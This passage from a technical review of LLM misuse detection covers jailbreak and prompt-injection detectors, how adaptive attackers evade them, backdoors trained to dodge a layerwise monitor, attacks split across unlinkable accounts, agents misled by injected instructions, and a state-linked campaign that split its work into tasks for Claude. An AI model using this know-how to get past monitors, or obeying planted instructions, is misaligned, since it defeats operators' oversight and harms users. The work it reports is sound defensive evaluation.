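A new product feature, a launch in a new country or the start of exam season can bring in legitimate requests that the baseline does not cover. In PIDS-Bench, a simple classifier based on word frequencies flagged none of 250 harmless medical texts but 25% of 250 harmless legal ones. At that rate, if legal questions rose from zero to 4% of a service's traffic, they would add one percentage point to its false-positive rate.

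When legitimate traffic changes, alarms rise in one language, feature or group of customers, and the flagged requests resemble each other. A wave of attacks can look similar, though it often comes from fewer or newer accounts, so an analyst has to read a sample of the requests to tell the two apart. If the requests are legitimate, the operator should add them to the baseline and set the threshold again.

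#### The model changes

An update to the model can shift every hidden state and output probability. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this by adding noise to the embeddings that a toxicity classifier used. The classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, which is chance level, but its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. An operator who monitored only confidence might not have noticed the failure.

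The simulation is weaker evidence about real updates than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes the noise as a rotation of about one degree. But by the paper's own formula for random noise, a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions adds a vector of length 0.6 to an embedding of length 1, which would rotate it by about 31 degrees. The researchers also caution that real updates may cause a different kind of change. Their advice to treat a classifier as specific to one model version and retrain it after every update is still sound.

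A retrained detector needs a new threshold even if its design and data are the same. Shire and Kim trained their DeBERTa classifier five times and changed only the random seed. The threshold with the best F1 score on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although overall performance was similar each time.

A model update usually appears in the log as a change across all users on one day, along with a shift in the scores of the operator's daily set of harmless prompts. But the detector can stop recognising attacks while the number of alarms stays normal, as happened in the simulation, so the operator should also replay a fixed set of known attacks.

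#### Attacks enter the baseline

If the supposedly clean baseline traffic contains attacks, their high scores push the threshold up. Suppose 50 of its 10,000 requests are attacks, and all 50 score higher than every legitimate request. An operator who wants 0.1% false positives sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, which belongs to an attack. The detector will then flag only about one in five similar attacks.

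Contamination therefore matters most when the alarm budget is small. If 0.1% of the requests in a baseline are attacks, they do little harm to a detector with a 5% budget but can badly distort one with a 0.01% budget. The risk is especially high when a detector automatically adds accepted requests to its baseline, because every missed attack makes similar ones look more normal. Operators can reduce the risk by reviewing additions, limiting the share that comes from any one account and keeping an old baseline for comparison.

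A poisoned baseline is the hardest of these problems to notice because it can look like an improvement. After the operator rebuilds the baseline, false alarms in the log fall below the budget.

| Cause | Alarms in live traffic | Fixed harmless prompts | Replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legitimate traffic | Rise in one group of requests | Same scores as before | Still flagged |
| Wave of attacks | Rise, often from a few accounts | Same scores as before | Still flagged |
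| Model update | May rise, fall or stay the same for everyone | Scores usually shift together | May pass |
| Attacks in the baseline | Fall after a rebuild | Few or none flagged | Those like the hidden attacks pass |

Daily counts also vary by chance. If a detector raises an average of 100 independent false alarms a day, about 95% of days will have between 80 and 120, so a count of 150 is cause for concern but 115 is not. If the average is five a day, fewer than one day in 100 should have none. A day without alarms soon after a rebuild is therefore a good reason to replay the known attacks.

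## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Replaying known attacks tests whether a detector still recognises them, but not how it would cope with an adaptive attacker, who knows how the detector works and shapes the attack to pass it. The people who made the known attacks usually had no reason to avoid that detector, so a high detection rate shows only that it catches attacks that weren't designed to evade it. The results given earlier for Candogan and colleagues' output-probability detector and Sekar and colleagues' email detector have this limitation.

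### New attacks made for an old target

In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) tested defences with the simple rule that a model must never write the word "purple". A program can check this without error, so a vague definition of harm cannot explain a failure. They fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models to obey the rule, added other defences, and tested the models on 285 questions that invite the word.

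One of these defences was extra training on prompts with GCG suffixes. The retrained models resisted every suffix in a set not used in training, but the researchers had made that set against the original models. When they made suffixes against the retrained models, the defence held on fewer than 9% of the questions.

The table shows the share of attacked questions on which each defence kept the word out of the answer. Llama-IT is an early Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions.

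| Defence | Stored attacks, all models | Remade attacks, Llama-IT | Remade attacks, Vicuna | Remade attacks, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training on attacks | 100% | 8.7% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% | 6.7% | 24.2% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 99.6–100% | 10.2% | 37.5% | 17.9% |

The filter measured perplexity over the whole prompt, so the result does not cover filters that score short windows. The models are also old, and the attacker had their weights. The size of the drop still matters, because anyone who had seen only the results on stored attacks would have called all three defences nearly perfect. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a similar pattern for most of the twelve published defences they attacked.

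### What a test has to state

A claim that a detector resists adaptive attackers means little without the test conditions. An attacker may know only the general method, or may also have the model's weights, the baseline and the threshold. A test report should state what the attacker knew, how many attempts they were allowed, whether they saw the detector's verdict after each one, and the detector's false-positive rate.

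*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) tests two jailbreak detectors against an attacker who knows everything about the model and the detector but cannot change either. The attacker can only add text to the end of a harmful request and has 600 rounds of search per request. An attack succeeds if a separate judge rates the answer unsafe and the detector raises no alarm.

The paper defines the success rate as a share of harmful requests, but the rates in its tables include only the requests for which the search produced a finished attack. The highest rate in the main test, 53.4%, is 47 successes from 88 finished attacks. The researchers started with 100 requests, so the rate by their own definition is 47%.

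### Joint success

Passing the detector is useless to an attacker if the model then refuses, and a harmful answer is not a clean success if it sets off an alarm. Joint success counts the attempts that achieve both:

joint success = attack success × (1 − detection rate)

If 60% of attacks produce a harmful answer and the detector catches 70% of attacks, joint success is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%.

Zhang and colleagues report this measure for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), their neighbour-ranking detector, and their results show why the detection rate alone can mislead. In one setting, MTK caught only 29% of attacks, but only 21% of the attacks worked, so joint success was 15%. In another, MTK caught 75% of attacks, but joint success was higher, at 19%, because 75% of the attacks worked. Hiding from the detector apparently made the first attack much less effective.

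The formula is exact only if the detector catches working and failed attacks at the same rate. In the 60% example, suppose 60 of 100 attempts work and the detector flags 70. If it flags all 40 failures and 30 of the working attacks, joint success is 30%. If it flags all 60 working attacks, joint success is zero. Counting the attempts that both worked and evaded the detector is safer than multiplying two averages.

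### Why one known number is weak evidence

Llama-3-8B produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 hidden-state numbers for the last token of a prompt, and a typical detector reduces them to one score. Keeping that score normal puts only one constraint on the attacker, who can still change the hidden states in other ways.

The attacker has even more freedom in choosing the prompt. Choosing 20 tokens freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts. If only one in a million of them gives a normal reading, the attacker still has 10⁹⁴ to choose from.

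Counting those texts does not prove that an evasion exists, because nearly all of them would be useless to the attacker. A detector is hard to evade only if the change that produces the harmful answer also disturbs the detector's reading. When a detector scores well on stored attacks, it shows that the two occurred together in those attacks. An adaptive test checks whether an attacker can get the harmful answer without disturbing the reading.

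Measuring more values does not by itself make a detector safe either. Derya and Sunar cite work by Bailey and colleagues, who evaded detectors that measured distances over thousands of raw hidden-state values. Those attackers could alter the vectors fed into the model, which an ordinary user typing text cannot do.

### Defenders' tests of their own detectors

Zhang and colleagues adapted GCG separately to MTK and to four rival detectors that read hidden states or gradients. The first column below repeats the detection rates for ordinary GCG attacks on Llama 2, and the others show the results for the adapted attacks. Each threshold was meant to give 5% false positives.

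| Detector | Ordinary GCG caught, Llama 2 | Adapted GCG caught, Llama 2 | Adapted GCG caught, Vicuna | Joint success, Llama 2 | Joint success, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% | 17% | 13% |

The four failures are strong evidence that those detectors can be evaded, since one working attack is enough to show it. MTK's result is weaker evidence that it resists attack, because the failed attack may have been a poor one and the same people designed both MTK and the attack on it. Their search could follow the other detectors' scores directly but had to use an approximation of MTK's.

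The choice of figures also slightly favours MTK. The 17% comes from the attack that Zhang and colleagues call the strongest, but another of their attacks reached 19%. They also report an average detection rate of 85% over 27 settings on Llama 2. Seven of those settings produced almost no harmful answers, and MTK caught every attack in them. Without these seven, the average is 80%. A real attacker would choose the setting that worked best, so the 19% is more informative than any average.

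The sample behind these figures may be small. For the attack described as strongest, the nine detection rates include only four distinct values: 71%, 76%, 81% and 95%. A sample of 21 attacks could produce exactly these percentages, although the paper describes tests with 500. If the sample was 21, a measured rate of 76% is consistent with a true rate from about 55% to 89%.

Min and colleagues ran a different kind of test on Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), with an attacker who knows the whole method and computes the same baseline as the defender. The attacker plants a backdoor and, during training, also tries to keep LCF's score low when the trigger appears. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that passed LCF as the attacker put more weight on evasion. All the backdoors were in Llama-3-8B and made it insult the user.

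| Trigger | No pressure | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word (BadNet) | 0% | 0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Contextual phrase (Sleeper) | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Opening instruction (VPI) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 76.5% |

For LCF, in the last row, the detector caught every prompt under moderate pressure but missed three-quarters at the next level. If the test had stopped at moderate pressure, this backdoor would have looked like the easiest of the three to detect.

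Min and colleagues suggest that the other two backdoors have reached their limit, because more pressure would stop them from working. They tested no higher level, so this is a guess. They also chose three backdoors that LCF caught every time without pressure, and left out the types it already detected less reliably. LCF has not been tested this way against jailbreaks or prompt injections, where the attacker controls only the text. Min and colleagues leave that to future work.

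### JBShield and its replacement

Even a published adaptive test can give false reassurance, as JBShield's did. JBShield checks the hidden states for two signals, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers tested it against adapted GCG attacks on Llama-3-8B and reported that none succeeded. Derya and Sunar found no detailed description of those attacks and no public code for them, so they designed their own.

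The researchers' first attack on JBShield succeeded between 1% and 6.1% of the time. If they had stopped there, they could have honestly reported that JBShield withstood an attacker with full knowledge of it. Their final attack succeeded between 40.6% and 53.4% of the time in five configurations. An adaptive test therefore gives a lower limit on what attackers can do, and that limit depends on how hard the testers tried.

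The weakness was in the rule that combined the signals. One signal stayed above its threshold in every final attack, but JBShield flagged a prompt only when both did. After recalibration with 10 to 50 examples of each type of prompt, the attack still succeeded 43.6% to 64.1% of the time. JBShield has a second component that alters the hidden states to steer the model back towards refusal. With it, the attack still succeeded up to 30.7% of the time in the main tests and 38% after one recalibration.

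Derya and Sunar then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). RTV measures how closely a prompt's hidden states align with the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts. It takes this measurement at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to a group of harmless prompts and to a group of plainly harmful ones, and flags a prompt that is far from both. A plainly harmful request can therefore pass, and RTV relies on the model to refuse it.

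At a target false positive rate of 5%, RTV caught all 164 stored attacks that had been made against JBShield. Because those attacks weren't designed to evade RTV, the researchers made two new ones with full knowledge of it. The better one succeeded on 7 of 100 requests, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

The attacks failed because changes that weakened refusal also tended to make the 15 numbers abnormal. The model produced a non-refusing answer for 95% of the requests, but most of these attempts set off the alarm. This conflict between weakening refusal and keeping the numbers normal makes a detector hard to evade, and it is better evidence of robustness than the number of layers.

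However, the test allowed only one kind of attack, a searched suffix, and RTV is worse at catching readable jailbreaks. It flagged 72% of stored AutoDAN prompts and 58% of stored PAIR prompts, compared with 97% and 77% for JBShield. An attacker who knows RTV could therefore use PAIR instead. If half of the PAIR prompts produced harmful answers, and RTV missed 42% of those, joint success would be 21%, three times the rate in the adaptive test. All the tests also used one model, Llama-3-8B.

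### Do more layers or rank-based scores help?

Monitoring more layers can make evasion harder, but an operator still has to measure by how much. The common argument for it is that an attacker cannot control every layer at once, and the comparison within LCF partly supports this. A version that monitored a single layer let through between 35% and 98.5% of triggered prompts under adaptive training, while the full monitor did better in most cases. But the full monitor failed badly against one backdoor, and HiddenDetect, which combines several layers, caught only 4% of adapted attacks on Llama 2.

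Zhang and colleagues make a different argument for MTK. A prompt's rank among its neighbours changes in jumps, so an attacker cannot calculate which small edit would improve it and has to work with a smoother substitute. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this being a real obstacle, but it applies only to searches that need a smooth score. They did not test MTK against searches that work without one.

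### Keeping part of the detector secret

Another defence assumes that attackers know the method but not a secret key. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes the model so that its hidden states move towards a secret, randomly chosen direction when it writes something harmful and away from it otherwise. The monitor measures the cosine similarity between the hidden states and that direction over the whole answer.

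A guessed key is almost useless to an attacker because the random directions it produces will be nearly at right angles to the monitor's. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. An attacker can build a copy of the monitor with another key and test attacks on it, but the original may still catch an attack that evades the copy.

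Aremu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using ordinary AutoDAN and a version adapted to a stand-in for each monitor. The table gives the miss rate, which is the share of harmful answers that the monitor missed at a 1% false positive rate. It is higher than joint success because it counts only attempts that produced a harmful answer.

| Monitor | Secret key | Ordinary AutoDAN | Adapted AutoDAN |
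|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (reads text) | No | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (reads text) | No | 88% | 79% |
| ActProbe (reads hidden states) | No | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | Yes | 68% | 37% |

The adapted attack passed the watermark 37% of the time, less than half the rate for any monitor without a key. But three of the four monitors did better against the attacker who knew more. Extra knowledge cannot hurt an attacker who is free to ignore it, so the adapted attack may have been weaker in other ways, or the two columns may cover different kinds of prompts. Someone attacking the watermark would use the ordinary version, which passed 68% of the time. Across four kinds of ordinary attack, the watermark missed between 34% and 68% of harmful answers.

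Comparing each monitor's worst result, the watermark still does best, with 68% against 88% to 93% for the others. The comparison may even overstate how well the two text monitors resist attack. The researchers used a smaller Qwen3Guard model as the stand-in for both, but the monitors' weights are public, so an attacker could practise on exact copies.

Practising on several keys did not help the attacker much. Of 1,000 candidate attacks, 16 produced harmful answers and passed four monitors with different keys. Six of those 16 (37.5%) also passed a fifth monitor, but they were only 0.6% of the original 1,000.

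The protection lasts only as long as the key stays secret. The researchers selected attacks that passed one key, and between 24% and 59% of them also passed a different one. Replacing a leaked key means fine-tuning the model again. Fine-tuning also lowered average scores on seven benchmarks by up to 2.2 percentage points, with the largest loss in programming.

### Limiting attempts

In the watermark test, the attacker can query the model without limit but never learns whether the monitor raised an alarm. These conditions fit a silent monitor that flags conversations for later review, but not one that blocks answers, because each block reveals the monitor's verdict. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can see the verdicts, and they did not measure how much limiting the number of attempts would help.

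A simple calculation shows what a limit could achieve. Suppose each attempt has a probability s of joint success and d of raising an alarm, and the operator closes the account at the first alarm. If attempts are independent, the chance of a success before the account closes is:

s / (s + d)

With Zhang and colleagues' figures for Llama 2, this is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.76), or 18%, for MTK and 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.04), or 95%, for HiddenDetect. A limit on attempts therefore adds little to a detector that the attacker can usually pass. The limit also weakens quickly if the attacker can open new accounts. With five accounts, the chance of at least one success against MTK rises to about 64%.

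The rule would also close honest users' accounts. At a false-positive rate of 5% per request, 64% of them would lose their accounts within 20 requests if false alarms were independent. An operator would need a much lower rate, or would have to wait for several alarms before closing an account. No limit affects an attacker who can practise on their own copy of the model and the detector.

### What higher costs buy

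A detector that can be evaded may still force an attacker to search longer. Derya and Sunar report that the search against RTV took 13 times as many rounds per request as the search against JBShield, an average of 514.5 compared with 39.6. The JBShield average seems to leave out the 12 requests for which the search found nothing. If those ran to the limit of 600 rounds, the average for all 100 requests was about 107, and the increase is closer to fivefold.

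The number of rounds per successful attack is a better measure of the deterrent. On the same assumption, it rises from about 227 against JBShield to 7,350 against RTV, a factor of 32.

As with perplexity filters, making an attack harder to find deters attackers less when the attack can be reused. In Kim and colleagues' tests, each extra layer of training made the search longer. On Llama-IT, the search took 100 steps for the undefended model, more than 500 after fine-tuning and 2,300 after the extra training on attacks. But the suffix it finally produced worked on over 90% of the test questions, so the attacker had to run the search only once. An operator who relies on attacks being hard to find should therefore measure how often a successful attack works again on other requests, and compare the effort of finding it with that of the easiest alternative, which for RTV may be a readable jailbreak.

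## Checking which attacks leave the signal normal

A more robust detector may still catch an attacker who hides a deviation. If the attack causes no deviation in a signal, a better detector for that signal will not help, and the operator has to measure something else. To find such attacks, an operator can go through the ways harmful use can look ordinary and check each one against each signal.

### Harm and unusualness

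Drift detectors flag use that is unusual, not use that is harmful, so they miss harmful use that looks ordinary and flag some harmless use.

The premise holds for detectors fitted only to normal data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set MTK's threshold using only benign prompts, without any measure of harm. A classifier trained on attacks also fails if attacks and honest requests produce the same signal.

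The other premise also holds. Changing the baseline can change how unusual it is to ask an assistant for a guest list, but not how harmful the request is, which can depend on who is asking even when the wording stays the same.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. Smoke and fire are different things, but smoke alarms work because most fires produce smoke. How often harmful use looks ordinary is therefore an empirical question, and the answer limits what a detector can do. Suppose a share q of attacks produces the same range of readings as legitimate use. A detector with a false-positive rate of f flags only a share f of those attacks, so even if it catches all the others:

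highest possible detection rate = (1 − q) + q × f

If 40% of attacks look ordinary and the false-positive rate is 1%, the detection rate cannot exceed 60.4%.

Unusual use can be harmless. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tests JailDAM, a detector that compresses an input, reconstructs it and treats a large error as suspicious. Harmless medical questions from an unfamiliar dataset produced errors that overlapped heavily with those of unsafe inputs. Adding information about harm, by fitting separate models to benign and malicious examples and comparing their errors, raised the AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915.

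### An instruction that belongs in the document

Suppose a user asks an assistant to handle a book club's email. One message reads, "Dana has agreed to host, so please send everyone her address." The assistant should help if Dana did agree, but the message is an attack if she did not, and its wording doesn't show which is true.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, built 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in one clause. One email claims that the assistant is authorized to act, for example under a company policy, and the other makes a neutral request. Two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart.

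These values show that the classifiers barely respond to claims of authority. They do not give a miss rate for attacks, because some such claims are true and the neutral emails also invite a reply. More importantly, whether the assistant should reply depends on whether the user asked it to reply or only to summarize, and a detector that reads only the email gives the email the same score in both cases.

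Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that any fixed policy must either accept some false claims or reject some true ones. The argument depends on the agent being unable to check the claim, so an assistant that could ask Dana would avoid the problem.

Some detectors also miss plain instructions if the wording is harmless. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), three injection classifiers assigned attack probabilities of 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 to a benignly worded instruction inside a document. For one of them, the surrounding text caused the low score, because the same instruction scored 0.600 in neutral padding but 0.007 in coherent text of the same length.

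An attack may contain no instruction, only a false statement that the model is meant to believe. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that current defences look for instructions and so largely miss these attacks. Such attacks do not always succeed. The paper cites a test in which planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models.

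A detector that treats every instruction as an attack will raise false alarms on harmless ones. *AlignSentinel* (2026) therefore distinguishes between instructions that fit the user's or operator's wishes, instructions that conflict with them, and text without instructions. To do this, the detector must read the user's request as well as the document.

### Normal on one signal, abnormal on another

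An attack can leave one internal signal normal and disturb another. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five signals on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using 2,000 injections per model and 1,000 benign prompts with the same layout. They calculated AUROC separately for injections the model obeyed and those it did not.

PIShield classifies the hidden state of the prompt's last token. J-Lens translates hidden states into words the model might be about to use. Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction.

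| Signal | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

On Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker had almost the same overall AUROC (0.793 and 0.794), but PIShield was much worse at detecting the attacks that worked. A model may be more likely to resist an injection when it recognises one, which would leave a clearer trace of recognition in the failed attacks.

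About 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma were variants that the researchers had strengthened after the originals failed, so successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording. The pattern was the same on Qwen, where the share was only 7%. An operator should therefore measure detection of successful attacks separately.

### A project divided into ordinary requests

Suppose a man wants to find out about his surprise party. He asks an office assistant which bakery is delivering on Friday, which room is booked that evening and which colleagues are leaving early. Each question is ordinary, but he can work out the plan by combining the answers.

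*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a campaign that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its software divided the work into technical tasks for Anthropic's Claude model, and each task looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work.

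The campaign's sustained activity eventually led to its detection. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, so the pattern of use was unusual even when the individual tasks were ordinary. Anthropic does not say which measurement led to the detection, so the case does not test any drift detector. A slower campaign might have gone unnoticed for longer.

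Counting activity also requires the operator to know which requests belong together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studies defences that review a user's past queries, and its defender tracks each user through a stable account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks from accounts that the service cannot connect.

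The main argument compares two situations. In one, three strangers ask the three questions about the party. In the other, one man asks them from three accounts and combines the answers. If the service receives the same requests, account details and timing in both, every embedding, logit and hidden state it calculates from them has the same distribution, so it can't use these signals to tell the two situations apart.

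Some defences can still help. If honest users ask for the same pieces of information from long-standing accounts while attackers use new ones, account age can distinguish the two groups. But Sun and colleagues prove that for any fixed low limit on blocked honest requests, the attacker's chance of success approaches 100% as the number of retries grows.

Researchers tested ten defences on 91 tasks, using 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces of functionality that the attacks needed. Each defence could block no more than 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On types of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

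These results assume that the attacker can keep getting unlinkable accounts and knows how to divide the task. The proof does not cover defenders who check identities, charge for new accounts or have evidence of how people use the answers.

### A believable false purpose

The people behind the espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. In a milder case, someone posing as a guest's sister tells a hotel's assistant that she wants to send flowers to his room, in the same words his real sister might use.

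If both people send the same text to the same model, with the same history and settings, every measurement of the prompt is identical. The answers may differ because of random sampling, but that difference is unrelated to honesty. To tell the two people apart, the hotel needs a fact from outside the conversation, such as the guest's permission.

In practice, users who lie may word their requests differently from honest users, perhaps by explaining too much. A detector might catch some of them, but the operator would have to test this on matched examples from both groups.

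### Harm after the check

A detector that finishes before the answer starts cannot catch an attack that arrives later. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a shared photo album. The agent sorts 30 folders correctly, then opens a file containing an instruction to delete someone else's pictures. The normal reading at the start was correct because the original request was harmless. Checking the first five output tokens would also miss the attack, because the agent had not yet opened the file.

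*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a harm window for such cases, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. The median window was ten messages for divided requests but only two for injections. A monitor that checked every fifth message would check a message within a two-message window only 40% of the time.

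The researchers tested 17 configurations of monitors that read conversations as text. Those that judged the agent's actions had AUCs of up to 0.95 on divided requests and 0.99 on injections, while those that judged the incoming content scored as low as 0.52 on injections. That score was low partly because the benign examples contained the same injections, which the agent refused, so the incoming text could hardly distinguish the two groups. The test therefore shows that reading the input cannot reveal whether the agent obeyed, but not that content monitors fail to find injections.

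Even the monitors with high AUCs often raised their first alarm outside the harm window on divided requests. An alarm at any point counts toward a monitor's AUC, even if the agent has already sent the data.

### Images and sound

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a note and types, "Please do what this says." The typed text is the same whether the note contains a request for a soup recipe or a request to delete a calendar, so a perplexity filter or text encoder that receives only the typed words gives both the same score.

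Hidden states can carry information from an image because the model processes the image together with the text. The image version of MTK relies on this, but its published results do not cover speech. If a service transcribes speech first, a text detector can check the transcript, though it will miss anything the transcription leaves out.

### Other defences with assumptions about attacks

The August 2026 audit by Pratap and colleagues tested five other defences besides perplexity filtering. Nobody had adapted the jailbreak prompts to these defences, so the failures are not evidence of deliberate concealment. The table gives the average success rate of single-prompt attacks across six models.

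| Defence | What it does | What it assumes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote | The attack depends on a fragile string | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Removes text from the end and runs a safety filter on the rest | Removing the attack string exposes a harmful request | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill them in, and votes over seven copies | Filling the gaps removes the attack but keeps the meaning | 10.7% |
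| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt seven times and votes | Rewriting breaks the attack but keeps the meaning | 16.0% |

Pratap and colleagues argue that a role-play jailbreak spreads its effect through the whole prompt, so it still works after a defence changes a few characters or removes the end. With Erase-and-Check, the success rate was 13.16% whether the defence removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the text. This fits their explanation, but a safety filter that is poor at recognising role-play would produce the same pattern. Rewriting the prompt fails for a different reason, which is that a rewrite that keeps the prompt's meaning also keeps any attack that depends on that meaning.

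The small differences between the averages are not reliable. Erase-and-Check only blocks prompts, yet the attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0% to 11% under it, much as the rate on Gemma 4 rose under the perplexity filter. SmoothLLM appeared to raise the rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%, but this was one of 30 comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The largest change was a drop on Granite 4.1, from 56% to 28% under Self-Denoised Smoothing, so a defence can help on one model even when its main assumption seems wrong.

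The choice of model mattered more than the defence. Without any defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts. But a model that refuses single prompts may still comply when a request is split across several turns. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the four, and 75.7% of its four-turn conversations ended in a successful attack.

The fifth defence is the cumulative-sum conversation monitor described earlier, which flagged only 12.1% of successful attacks. The published design does not specify how to add up evidence, so Pratap and colleagues used their own rule. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the original monitor, whose designers reported 93% success on another benchmark. Their version's flag rate also did not track the attack success rate. It flagged 26.8% of conversations with Gemma 4, where 21% of attacks worked, but only 12.7% of those with DeepSeek-R1.

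### What the impossibility theorems prove

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two theoretical limits on filters that judge meaning. One uses Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have it or none do. A perfect filter for harmful programs would be such a procedure. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real computers. It also does not rule out a filter that is right about most programs.

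Their other result covers answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user requests, and that the filter must forbid an encoded answer if it would forbid the original. The filter has access to the answer but not the code. For example, a filter might allow the word "tea" and forbid "coffee". The user may have told the model to swap the two words, so "tea" could stand for "coffee", and the filter has to forbid it as well. The same reasoning applies to every allowed answer, so the filter must allow everything or nothing.

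This standard is very strict because it forbids any answer that could conceivably be a code. A filter that also reads the request may find the instruction that sets up the code. Glukhov and colleagues say the proof does not cover filters that combine inputs and outputs. They also leave out methods that read a model's internal representations.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on filters that read prompts. They use time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. Solving their puzzle means squaring a number r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes:

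f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

With n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5, the successive remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Someone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can replace the exponent 32 with its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which is 12. The result, 2¹² = 4,096, also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. When t is very large, this shortcut takes much less computation, so the puzzle's maker can lock a message quickly, while a filter without the primes may not have time to open it.

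In the proof, an attacker hides the locked message in normal-looking text. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose between plausible next words. The attacker replaces those numbers with the locked message, which looks random. A specially built model recovers the message from the word choices, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.

The theorem shows that if time-lock puzzles are secure, then for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is an attacker and a model for which no filter much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. This limit applies to filters that use perplexity from a small model or embeddings from a fast encoder.

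The theorem does not show that any model now in use can read such messages, and it gives no miss rate. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may be contrived, but they still conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports for a particular product. The theorem does rule out a vendor's claim that a fast external filter will protect every possible model against every prompt. The closest practical case is a downloaded model that an attacker has altered, because the attacker can influence how the model interprets a prompt.

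Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that read the model's answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. They construct both the model and the definition of harm for this proof, so it does not show that harm in ordinary answers cannot be recognised. These limits on external filters do not apply to detectors with full access to the model's weights, but that does not prove that such detectors work.

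### A coverage table

The table below combines published results with the reasoning in this section. "Measured" means a published test covers the case, and percentages are detection rates. "Expected" means the signal should miss the attack because of the data it uses, and "untested" means there is neither a result nor a strong argument either way. Unless a cell names another detector, the columns refer to an ordinary perplexity filter, Single Pass Detection, the email detector of Sekar and colleagues, and the layerwise monitor (LCF) of Min and colleagues.

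| Attack | Prompt perplexity | Output probabilities | Text embeddings | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made suffix (GCG) | Measured: 75–99% | Measured: 60–99.8% | Untested | Measured: 65.5–99% |
| Readable jailbreak | Measured: mostly missed | Measured: 71–100% for families in training, as low as 0% for others | Measured only in email pairs: 86–92% | Measured: 62–100% on two templates |
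| Conspicuous injected text | Measured: poor if readable | Untested | Measured with a clean copy: 86–98% | Measured: 100% |
| Injection that fits the task | Expected: missed | Untested | Expected: missed | Measured for code in code tasks: 43–100% |
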